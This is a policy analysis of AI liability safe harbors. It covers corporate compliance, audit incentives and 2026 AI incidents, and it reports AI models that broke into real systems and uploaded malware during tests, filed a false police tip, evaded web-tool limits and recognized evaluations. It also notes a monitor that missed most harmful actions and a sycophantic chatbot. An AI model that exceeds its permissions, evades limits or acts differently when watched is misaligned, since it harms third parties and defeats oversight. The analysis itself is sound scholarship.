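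Akey and Appel's study applies best to AI because it measured precautions, and because cleanup costs are large, uncertain and often arrive years after the decision that caused them. Managers still responded when the Supreme Court made parent companies less likely to have to pay those costs, so an AI developer may also respond to liability for a catastrophe that has never happened. The Texas results apply less well because they depend on insurers being able to tell safe companies from dangerous ones.

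The implant case shows that fear of a very large loss can also change what companies will sell, even when their own customers have done nothing wrong. Frontier developers are unlikely to leave the market as the polymer suppliers did, because AI models are the main business for several of them. They could more easily stop offering particular uses, such as help with biology research, where a rare misuse might be disastrous and the revenue is small. Whether that would do more harm than good depends on how much good research they blocked along with the misuse.

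The reassuring results from hospitals and vaccines apply least to AI. They concern frequent treatments and fairly common side effects, and provide no information about the worst case. Philipson and colleagues acknowledge that liability might affect how carefully a company manufactures a vaccine even after its design is fixed. A shield could leave the usual rate of side effects unchanged for many years and still make a contaminated batch more likely.

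## Evidence on compliance programs and outside audits

A court deciding whether a developer qualifies for a safe harbor will mostly see documents, such as a written policy, a test report or an auditor's certificate. If careful and careless companies can produce the same documents, the safe harbor protects both and gives neither a reason to take more care. For decades, employers and polluters in the United States have been able to use such documents to reduce their liability, so there is some evidence on whether the documents reflect how companies behave.

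### Programs that companies adopt for show

In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), Krawiec reviewed the research on corporate compliance programs and argued that many may be largely for show. The outward signs of a good program are easy to copy, and courts have trouble telling after a violation whether the program ever worked. A company might want an ineffective program because breaking the law is profitable when penalties are low or detection is unlikely. Its managers might also gain from misconduct while others bear most of the losses. Honest companies also waste money on programs they don't need because they fear harsh treatment if something goes wrong.

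More than 90 percent of Fortune 500 companies had an ethics code, but there was little evidence that codes change behavior. Krawiec describes a researcher's interviews with 57 employees at four large Canadian companies. The researcher concluded that codes changed what people did only on very rare occasions. Some of the employees had never consulted theirs.

Federal sentencing guidelines reduce a convicted company's penalty if it had an "effective" compliance program. Krawiec found three large studies of the measures the guidelines recommend, and none showed that the measures reduced violations. In one, Marie McKendall and two colleagues found that companies with these measures committed more willful and repeated violations of workplace safety rules.

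Companies with hazardous plants or bad safety records have more reason to adopt a program, which could produce that correlation even if the programs did not make workplaces more dangerous. The same tendency could make a useful program look useless. The studies give reason to doubt that having a program proves a company took care, but they do not show that programs can never work.

### How judges came to trust procedures

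Employers already have a good-faith defense much like the one AI developers might want. In *Kolstad v. American Dental Association* (1999), the Supreme Court held that an employer need not pay punitive damages for a manager's discrimination if the employer had made good-faith efforts to obey the law. The employee can still recover ordinary damages. A year earlier, the Court had created a complete defense to some harassment claims. It applied if the employer did not know about a supervisor's harassment and had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and if the employee had unreasonably failed to use the complaint procedure.

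Krawiec shows that many lower courts treated a written policy as enough, though the Court never said it was. In 2002, a federal appeals court ruled for a Tennessee agency because the agency had an anti-harassment policy, a complaint procedure the employee had not used, and a two-hour training session. In another case, a supermarket employee had complained informally to three managers. The court held that the company did not know about the harassment, because the employee had not used the channels named in its policy. By the same logic, an engineer's warning to a manager might not count against an AI developer whose protocol required a formal report.

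In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) studied how common this reasoning was in a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly inferred fair treatment from the mere presence of procedures such as formal evaluations and grievance systems. Employers had adopted these procedures to show they took the law seriously, and over time lawyers and judges came to see them as compliance itself.

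*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same sample to examine who won. It counted a judge as deferring only if the judge treated a procedure as evidence of fairness without examining whether it worked, or despite strong evidence that it did not. In a New York case from 2000, the employer's policy was for employees to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser. The judge acknowledged the flaw but wrote that "any reasonable policy will do" and ruled for the employer.

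By 1999, trial judges were deferring to at least one employer procedure in more than 35 percent of opinions. In appeals courts, the share rose from zero in the sample before 1980 to almost 30 percent by the mid-1990s. The odds that the employee would win anything were about two thirds lower for each procedure a judge accepted without scrutiny, and about 70 percent lower for each one a judge examined and found adequate. Employers therefore gained almost as much from an unexamined procedure as from one found adequate.

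Krieger and colleagues could not show that deference caused the employers' victories, since a judge who had already decided for the employer might have cited its policies as support. But the link between deference and employer victories also appeared when they compared opinions by the same judge, and it was stronger among liberal judges, who were otherwise somewhat more favorable to employees. Deliberate bias is therefore unlikely to explain all of it.

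The objective good-faith test is demanding only if judges look beyond a developer's documents, and these findings suggest that they may not. Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer when the law required them to rule on something they could not observe, such as an employer's motives. Most judges would find the quality of a developer's safety testing about as hard to observe. But judges were also most likely to defer when plaintiffs lacked clout, and the families of a hundred victims could probably hire better lawyers and experts than a single dismissed employee could.

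Some procedures do work. Krieger and colleagues cite research showing that plans that held employers accountable for concrete goals increased the number of women and minority managers, whereas diversity training did little. Similarly, a safe harbor that required a developer to fix the dangers its tests revealed would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone than one that required a testing policy.

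### Credit for finding and reporting problems

The case for rewarding compliance depends on companies often knowing more about their own misconduct than the government does. Under strict liability, a company that investigates its employees and reports what it finds may only make itself more likely to be penalized. In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) therefore favor high penalties that courts reduce for companies that monitor their employees, investigate suspicions and report violations.

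They do not favor immunity. A company that did everything right would still owe the harm divided by the probability of detection. Suppose a violation causes $100 million of harm, and a company that monitors and reports properly ends up paying in half of all cases. It should owe $200 million each time it pays, so that its average payment per violation equals the harm. If a hidden violation had a one-in-five chance of discovery, the penalty for hiding it would have to exceed $1 billion for reporting to be cheaper.

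The discount of at least 80 percent in this example gives the company a strong reason to report the violation, but the company still has a reason to prevent it. Immunity for reporting would remove the reason to prevent it. Immunity for having a compliance program, with no duty to report, would not even encourage disclosure.

The scheme works only if the company can pay the penalties. A developer with $500 million in assets would expect to lose only $100 million by hiding the violation, so it would not report it if reporting meant paying $200 million. The penalties in the state AI laws are far too small to make developers report, so the larger threat has to come from injury suits, which a broad safe harbor would remove.

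By the end of 1996, at least 18 states protected companies' internal environmental audits in some way, and some gave companies immunity for violations they found, disclosed and corrected. The EPA announced that it would generally not bring criminal charges against companies that took proper steps to prevent, report and correct violations. Arlen and Kraakman judged that the states' protection for audit reports gave companies too little incentive to monitor, investigate and report.

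Reducing penalties for companies that report their own violations probably works only if companies also fear that inspectors will catch them. A company that expects no inspection gains nothing by coming forward. Companies that volunteer may also be unusually willing to improve, so a good record among them would be weak evidence that the reduced penalties had made them more careful.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

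Legislators who distrust a company's own account can require an outside audit, but an auditor who depends on the company for business has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on this problem is *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in the industrial Indian state of Gujarat.

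Gujarat had required yearly audits of its heavily polluting plants since 1996. Each plant chose and paid an audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and send a report to the plant and the regulator. Audit teams needed new certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification, and the regulator could then void its reports for other plants as well.

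Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the required measurements cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a new arrangement, which changed four things:

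- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

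Near the end of the second year, the colleges took repeat readings at plants under the old system, which the plants' auditors did not expect. The auditors had reported only 7 percent of these plants as over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the repeat readings put 59 percent over it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' figures were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the repeat readings. A figure slightly under the limit presumably raised less suspicion than a very low one.

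Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings across all pollutants as within the limit. Such false reports were about 80 percent less common under the new system. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Plants in the new arrangement responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, mainly because their wastewater was cleaner. The size of this effect is less certain than the improvement in reporting, because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

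Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It ordered or threatened to close a plant, or cut off its utilities, in more than 70 percent of its actions over readings above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of those over readings only slightly above it. Accurate audits seem to have changed a plant's behavior only where it expected the regulator to act on them.

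Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they could not measure each one's effect. But reported pollution jumped when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. There was also tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate after a repeat visit to one of their clients. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without checks, an auditor could pocket a higher fee, and if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business.

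The new system cost about $1,300 per plant, and the researchers estimated the benefits at $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. The experiment lasted only two years, and the people making the repeat visits might eventually have colluded with auditors too.

### Auditors for AI developers

According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and the developer will hire the auditor and may pay it. This is the most important similarity to Gujarat's old system. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. These rules prevent the crudest forms of bribery, but a developer that dislikes an honest report can hire a different auditor the next year.

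Latham & Watkins expects few firms to have both the technical expertise and the independence that the law requires. A small pool makes it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor, but it could also leave an auditor financially dependent on only one or two clients.

The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and whether it has "substantially complied" with the law, which includes following its own safety framework. In Gujarat, by contrast, the government set the pollution limits. An honest auditor in Illinois might therefore have to approve a developer that faithfully ran a weak test, such as the written quiz on nerve agents in the earlier example. Better incentives for auditors would make the audit report more accurate but would not improve the test.

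Confidentiality also makes it harder to check an auditor's work later. Auditors will see the unredacted documents they need, but developers may make them work on the premises and restrict copying and note-taking to protect trade secrets and dangerous information. The state will receive only a redacted copy of the report, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). In Gujarat, by contrast, the regulator received the pollution readings themselves, and plants cleaned up because they expected it to use them.

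Illinois could copy much of the Gujarat reform without building a new system. Levi and colleagues explain that the state can already charge large developers fees to cover the law's administrative costs. Legislators could pay auditors from a similar fund and have a state agency assign them. Yearly reassignment might be wasteful because an auditor needs time to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated audits. Government examiners could repeat a random sample of the safety tests without warning. Such checks would work better for tests with a clear score than for judgments about whether managers take safety seriously.

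A clean report from the Illinois audits does not give the developer immunity. An auditor would face much more pressure if it did. In the earlier economic example, a safe harbor set at $800 million of safety spending was worth $850 million to the solvent developer. A company with that much at stake could offer a cooperative auditor years of well-paid work and still gain far more than it paid.

Dean Ball's plan for competing private certifiers relies on the threat that a negligent certifier will lose its license and its clients will lose their immunity. Gujarat's rules contained a very similar threat, since an auditor's dishonesty could void its reports for other plants. False reports were still routine, most likely because hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. Ball's commission would need to check certifiers' work at random and be willing to act on what it found.

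Certifiers under Ball's plan would also write the safety standards, which gives developers a second way to seek leniency, by choosing a certifier with weak standards. Repeating a certifier's tests can reveal false results, but not whether its standard is too weak. The commission would have to judge the standards themselves, which would require much of the expertise that private bodies are meant to supply under the plan.

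Ball could reply that AI certifiers would have more to lose than small audit firms in Gujarat, because a catastrophe involving a certified model would ruin the certifier's reputation. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in markets with a few large auditors, but think recent American experience shows it is unreliable without oversight. Reputation would be a particularly weak check on catastrophic risk, because a lenient certifier might collect fees for many years before one of its clients caused a disaster.

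A good-faith rule also raises the question of whether a developer may rely on a clean report from an auditor it chose. Many plant owners in Gujarat had little reason to believe the official reports of their compliance. A judge who treated those reports as proof of good faith, as judges often treated employers' policies, would still have protected the owners. Legislators could avoid this by protecting a developer's reliance on an audit only if an independent body assigned the auditor and the developer gave the auditor every relevant test result.

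## How AI developers have behaved under safety rules and lawsuits

AI developers' conduct since 2025 offers some evidence of how they respond to safety rules and lawsuits. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on drivers or polluters, because the large American developers faced much the same laws, press coverage and political pressure at about the same time, and there is no similar unaffected group to compare them with. The cases below show what a few companies did, but they seldom show why the companies did it.

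### Promises that developers write for themselves

California's SB 53 made the largest AI developers' safety frameworks enforceable in January 2026. About six weeks later, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. The dispute was over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described as the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk. The framework requires special safeguards for models at that risk level, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

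OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards applied only if a high-risk model could also work independently for long periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report released with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no such ability, although the company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and saw no ambiguity. The Midas Project added that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the alleged violation remains unproven.

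The dispute involves OpenAI's beliefs about what the framework meant and what the model could do. If a safe harbor required actual compliance, it would not matter whether OpenAI sincerely held either belief. An objective good-faith rule would protect OpenAI if a reasonable company could have read the framework the same way and trusted the same tests.

Ordinary negligence law excuses a defendant's reasonable guess at the meaning of a vague statute that someone else wrote. OpenAI, however, wrote its own safety framework and could have clarified the vague text before the release, as the Midas Project pointed out. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and legislators could apply the same principle to safety frameworks. Otherwise developers would benefit from vague drafting, because they could later choose among more interpretations in good faith.

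A developer can also change a promise instead of breaking it. In February 2026, Anthropic ended its policy of pausing development when an internal review classified a model as dangerous, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments* (2026). The company cited competitive pressure and the lack of federal regulation. The change came within two months of SB 53 taking effect, which fits the prediction that developers will promise less once their promises are binding. But the company did not cite SB 53 as a reason, and the timing could easily be a coincidence.

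Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants stricter federal rules, argues that SB 53 would allow a company to say it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk. A company can drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. The group also notes that the state has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

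The Codex dispute began when outsiders read public documents. Outsiders can notice that a promised safeguard seems to be missing, but they usually can't tell whether a developer ran a test properly. So a shortage of proven violations doesn't show that developers are keeping their promises.

By August, a month after its models hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53, a bill it had lobbied against a year earlier. An expert who spoke to Fortune (2026) suggested that tougher rules might also protect OpenAI's lead over its competitors. Supporting a stricter law is much easier than taking more care, so the change of position is weak evidence of how carefully OpenAI was testing its models.

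### When honest beliefs were wrong

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed several mistaken beliefs it had held about its models and tests. Four of its Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations during cybersecurity exercises in which the task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public collection from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

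This is close to the earlier hypothetical in which a software error silently skips half of a developer's tests. People at Anthropic apparently sincerely believed that the exercises were sealed off, and the company thinks the incidents would not have occurred if they had been. Whether the belief was reasonable depends on what a careful company would have checked. Rep. Casar's office asked in a letter whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, an AI security firm, had noticed unexpected network traffic before July 23, and whose job it was to review the logs. A judge applying an objective standard would need the same answers.

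Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents and found three. The search missed a fourth from January 2026, which the company discovered in August while assembling records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. A developer that stopped after the first search could have reported too few incidents in good faith.

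Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they thought everything was simulated. When researchers later replayed parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. The July account is the kind of early mistake that SB 53's good-faith exception for statements could excuse.

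Smaller incidents raise the same issues. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes models that exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact".

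One of the forms Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages, and late on July 18 it sent a tip claiming to have seen someone matching a description near the scene. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. ABC News reported in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) that the police system flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached detectives.

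The list of forbidden actions looks thorough, but it omits submitting a form that goes to the police. If a safe harbor required only that a developer give its model sensible written restrictions, Anthropic would probably have qualified. A court hearing a negligence claim could ask whether Anthropic should have banned all submissions to live websites, or used copies of the pages, which would have cost little. Anthropic found the tip on September 28, after 72 days, and told the police nine days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". They couldn't complain about the tip before they knew it was false, so when anyone outside Anthropic learned of the mistake depended on the company's own monitoring.

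### Why passing a test proves less than it used to

Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic rated its behavior as roughly comparable to that of the earlier Opus 4.8 and better than that of other developers' models. Anthropic also warned that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions in pursuit of a user's goal. After the break-ins, researchers built a simulated exercise that could not be solved within its stated limits. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 39 percent for Opus 4.8. These figures do not measure how often the models misbehave for ordinary customers, because the software running the exercise tried to provoke them. But the gap between the models is large, and the earlier testing had not revealed behavior this severe.

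Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, but it has since added one. It says that how to build tests that represent a model's behavior in use is an open research question. OpenAI had acknowledged a related gap in August 2025, when it said that ChatGPT's safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long conversations. A test that used only short exchanges would miss that failure, however carefully the company ran it.

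Models can also recognize tests. Anthropic found from Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity that the model could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, although this had so far had only modest effects on its behavior. Sonnet 5's outputs also mentioned possible testing significantly more often than those of earlier models, a trend that Anthropic thinks deserves close attention. Mythos 5's written reasoning did not always mention when the model recognized a possible test, so a tester could not rule out such recognition by reading it.

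A hypothetical example shows how much less a passed safety test tells a developer if some dangerous models can recognize tests. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, that safe models always pass the test, and that the test catches 80 percent of dangerous ones. The chance that a model that passes is dangerous is then 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.90), or 2.2 percent. If half of all dangerous models recognize the test and behave well until it is over, the test catches only 40 percent of dangerous models, and the chance that a model that passes is dangerous rises to 6.3 percent.

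If no model recognized tests, passing a second, independent test of the same quality would reduce the chance of danger from 2.2 percent to 0.4 percent. With the test-aware models, the chance would fall only from 6.3 to 5.5 percent, because a model that recognized the first test would also recognize the second. More such tests would never bring the chance below about 5.3 percent. A judge who saw many passed tests could easily overlook this limit.

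A model that is aware of being tested may misbehave more than it would in real use. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, the models did serious harm only when they had said that at least part of the situation was fake. However, Mythos 5 also reached that conclusion about systems that were real.

Monitoring a model after release could make up for weak tests, but monitoring can fail for similar reasons. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, apparently because the model's written reasoning kept describing the environment as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. The classifiers that Anthropic uses to stop customers from hacking would have blocked the attack, but the company had left them off because they interfere with cybersecurity tests.

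A passed safety test is much weaker evidence of safety for an AI model than for a bridge or a vaccine, because a model may notice that it is being tested. This weakens a good-faith defense that requires the developer to have reasonably believed the model was safe. The developer would need other grounds for that belief, such as limits on what the model can access. An unreliable test does not weaken a defense that requires only a reasonable belief that the developer followed the rules, because the developer did run the test.

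A condition about recklessness creates a different problem, because a developer that publishes doubts about its own tests gives future plaintiffs evidence that it knew of the danger, while one that never examined its tests closely creates no such evidence. Legislators could borrow from Utah's data-breach law, which protects companies that look for their own weaknesses, and provide that an honest account of a test's limits does not by itself prove recklessness. The developer should still have to explain why it released the model despite those limits.

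### Lawsuits over chatbots

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety is to make AI's creators liable for what they build, Stanciuc reported. The longest series of lawsuits against AI companies over physical harm involves chatbots and their users, many of them teenagers. SB 3444, the stalled Illinois immunity bill, would not have shielded companies from such claims, because each involves far fewer than 100 people.

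In October 2024, a Florida mother sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company announced new protections for minors at almost the same time. In October 2025, after more families had sued, it said it would stop letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters, a large concession for a service popular with teenagers. In its announcement, the company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. California's governor had signed a law on companion chatbots about two weeks earlier.

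OpenAI's timeline is similar. The parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company on August 26, 2025. A week later, OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT. The Federal Trade Commission then opened an inquiry into chatbots from seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, and OpenAI released the controls at the end of September. Engineers seldom design such controls in a week, so the lawsuit may have hurried an announcement that was already coming.

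The next wave of suits came after those controls, so the filings cannot explain them. Two legal groups filed seven cases in California on November 6, 2025, on behalf of teenagers and adults, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). But liability is supposed to change companies' conduct by making them expect suits. Once one family had sued, the company and its competitors could expect others to follow. Comparing a company's conduct before and after each filing would therefore miss much of any deterrent effect.

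OpenAI had already corrected one fault without a lawsuit of this kind. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days, after users complained that it had become absurdly flattering. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) later cited as an admission the company's explanation that the model had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". Customer complaints can evidently prompt a quick fix when the fault is obvious to customers. They would be much less effective against a fault that customers enjoyed or one that harmed only third parties.

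Developers faced other pressures at the same time as the lawsuits. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026), a law firm's roundup for June 2026, covers a new suit over a teenager's overdose death, Florida's suit against OpenAI, the federal suspension of Mythos 5, and developments in New York, Illinois, Colorado and Connecticut. If OpenAI had made ChatGPT safer that summer, it could have been responding to a court, a legislature, a federal agency or its own customers. The public learned the families' stories largely through their lawsuits, which makes it especially hard to separate the fear of damages from the fear of bad publicity.

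The Florida case could change OpenAI's conduct in another way, because the Florida Department of Legal Affairs asks the court to stop what it calls unfair and deceptive practices and to hold Altman personally liable. If a judge ordered changes to ChatGPT, OpenAI would make them because it had to, not because it was deterred. The claim against Altman is a stronger test of deterrence, because a chief executive may care more about a judgment against him personally than about one the company pays, unless the company or an insurer would cover the personal judgment too.

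The companies' internal records would be better evidence than dates. The November suits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and manipulative. If the cases reach discovery, plaintiffs may obtain the messages in which managers discussed the release, and perhaps later messages about why they added safeguards. A broad safe harbor that let judges dismiss cases early would keep much of this material private.

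If the allegations are true, OpenAI could hardly call the release an honest mistake, so a defense that requires actual good faith should not protect it. A defense based on following a safety framework might, because the frameworks that SB 53 requires concern catastrophic risks. A company could follow one fully while selling a chatbot that encouraged a lonely teenager to depend on it.

### Disclosure and repairs after an incident

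The 2026 incidents so far provide little support for critics' prediction that fear of liability will make companies stop looking for problems and talking about them. Anthropic released the full Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to let its employees share confidential information with METR. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face hack, which also led to a lawsuit, according to ABC News. In its October report, Anthropic gave few details about the organizations its models had affected, citing their requests and the risk of exposing weaknesses in their systems.

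Legal caution may still have affected what the companies left out. Casar complains in his letter that Anthropic had not answered an earlier question about whether anyone noticed strange network traffic before July 23. If someone had, saying so would help a plaintiff prove negligence, so a lawyer might well advise a company not to answer. Or Anthropic may still have been investigating and not yet known the answer.

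Officials were also pressing for disclosure. Anthropic briefed the White House about the October cases, and that same evening the administration's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, warning that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". The warning came too late to explain Anthropic's report, but it will make the reasons for the next company's disclosure harder to determine.

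Both companies also made costly changes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly reaches the internet, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. According to Casar's letter, OpenAI isolated the model involved in its incident and delayed its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. Such a delay can easily cost more than $1 million, the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53.

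Supporters of a safe harbor could cite the delayed training run as evidence that developers have strong reasons to be careful besides the threat of damages. OpenAI had its reputation to protect and depended on the goodwill of other technology companies. But no safe harbor protected OpenAI when it delayed the run, and it could expect lawsuits over the hack, so we do not know whether it would have waited as long if it had been immune.

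## One AI accident judged under five liability rules

Suppose a hotel chain asks an AI agent to find out why some guests have not received their refunds. The agent finds leaked passwords online, uses them to enter the systems of several payment companies, and deletes millions of transaction records that it mistakes for duplicates. Nobody told it to enter those systems, and nobody notices until card payments start failing. The payment companies spend $800 million restoring their records and lose $1 billion in revenue. Shops that cannot take cards lose another $1.2 billion in sales, for a total of $3 billion in damage.

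The agent's developer has $40 billion in assets. It had published its own safety protocol and followed it. Before the release, an employee proposed one more test, which would give the agent a task it could not finish within its permissions and check whether it broke into a simulated payment system. A manager rejected the test because the protocol did not require it. The accident and all its figures are fictional, but Anthropic added a similar test in 2026, after its models had broken into real systems.

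### Ordinary negligence

The victims have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that a careful company would have run the test, and that running it would have prevented the break-in.

The first of these requirements separates the payment companies from the shops. Ramakrishnan explains that negligence law compensates people for damage to their property and for the financial losses that follow, but seldom for financial loss alone. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint*, a shipyard had carelessly dropped a steamboat's propeller, and the Supreme Court held that the yard owed nothing to a company that merely had a contract with the boat's owner. The shops are in much the same position, so they would probably recover nothing. The payment companies could claim $1.8 billion if the court treats deleted records as damaged property, but they may have no claim if it treats them as mere information.

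Ramakrishnan wants courts to fill this gap by recognizing a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. Breaking into a company's systems and deleting its records would qualify. But this duty would extend the law, and a judge could refuse to recognize it.

The jury would next decide whether skipping the test was careless. Suppose the test and the repairs it led to would have cost $10 million and cut the chance of this accident from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The expected saving is half a percent of $3 billion, or $15 million, so the developer was negligent. If the test would have cut the chance by only 0.2 percentage points, the expected saving is $6 million and the developer was right to skip it. Nobody knows the true figures, so the jury would have to choose between the two sides' experts.

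The developer might reply that its competitors don't run the test either, which would help its defense but not settle the matter. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo.

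The victims must also show that the test would have made a difference. According to Ramakrishnan, Gabriel Weil argues that the opacity of AI models makes this too difficult, which is one of Weil's reasons for preferring strict liability. It may be easier than usual in this case, because experts could run the skipped test now if the developer has kept the model. A jury would probably be impressed if the agent broke into the simulated system in seven of ten runs. If the agent never broke in, that would prove less, since the model might have recognized that it was being tested.

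Even a damning result does not prove that managers would have acted on it. Ramakrishnan notes that courts often relax the requirement for this kind of proof when the negligence is clear. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain chose not to search for a crew member who had fallen overboard and was last seen more than five hours earlier. The court ordered full damages, although the family could not prove that a search would have saved him.

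The developer holds most of the evidence, including the employee's proposal, the manager's reply and the model itself. The victims can get it only through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant records. They also need experts to interpret it. Ramakrishnan points out that many independent testers used to work for the leading developers and may still own shares in them or depend on them for access to models.

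If the payment companies win, the developer pays up to $1.8 billion, less any share the jury assigns to others. If they lose, the victims bear the entire loss. Other developers then have a reason to take their employees' suggestions seriously, but also a reason to discourage employees from putting suggestions in writing.

### Letting the accident count as evidence

Ramakrishnan thinks victims should not always have to find the rejected proposal. Under what he calls a behavioral malfunction doctrine, a jury could infer negligence from the agent's conduct alone. In a stronger version, the developer would have to persuade the jury that it had been careful. Courts already allow a similar inference, called *res ipsa loquitur*, for the kinds of accidents that ordinarily result from negligence.

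He suggests defining a malfunction as conduct that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, as conduct that violates clear public expectations of safety, or as conduct that violates the developer's own intentions for the model. The break-in would probably meet all three definitions. The victims would still have to prove that the agent caused their losses.

The change would matter most in settlement talks. If it raised the payment companies' chance of winning from 40 to 60 percent, their $1.8 billion claim would be worth $1.08 billion instead of $720 million, before legal costs. The change would also make smaller victims more willing to sue.

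One objection is that lawsuits are useful partly because plaintiffs uncover evidence of carelessness, and the embarrassment can hurt a company more than the damages do. Plaintiffs who can win without that evidence may not look for it. Ramakrishnan replies that they would still have a reason to, because proof of serious wrongdoing can bring punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish and deter. Families suing OpenAI, for example, have alleged that it rushed its safety testing. Ramakrishnan also thinks it may be wrong to make victims with good claims pay for an investigation that benefits everyone else.

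A harder problem is that the inference depends on how often careful developers have such accidents. If even well-tested agents occasionally break into a system over billions of tasks, one break-in is only weak evidence that this developer was careless.

### A rebuttable presumption of care

Now suppose a statute presumes that a developer took reasonable care if it followed its protocol. This would probably help the developer little, because the victims already had to prove a lack of care. In many courts, a presumption no longer applies once the other side produces some contrary evidence. The employee's proposal would probably be enough, and the trial would then proceed as under ordinary negligence.

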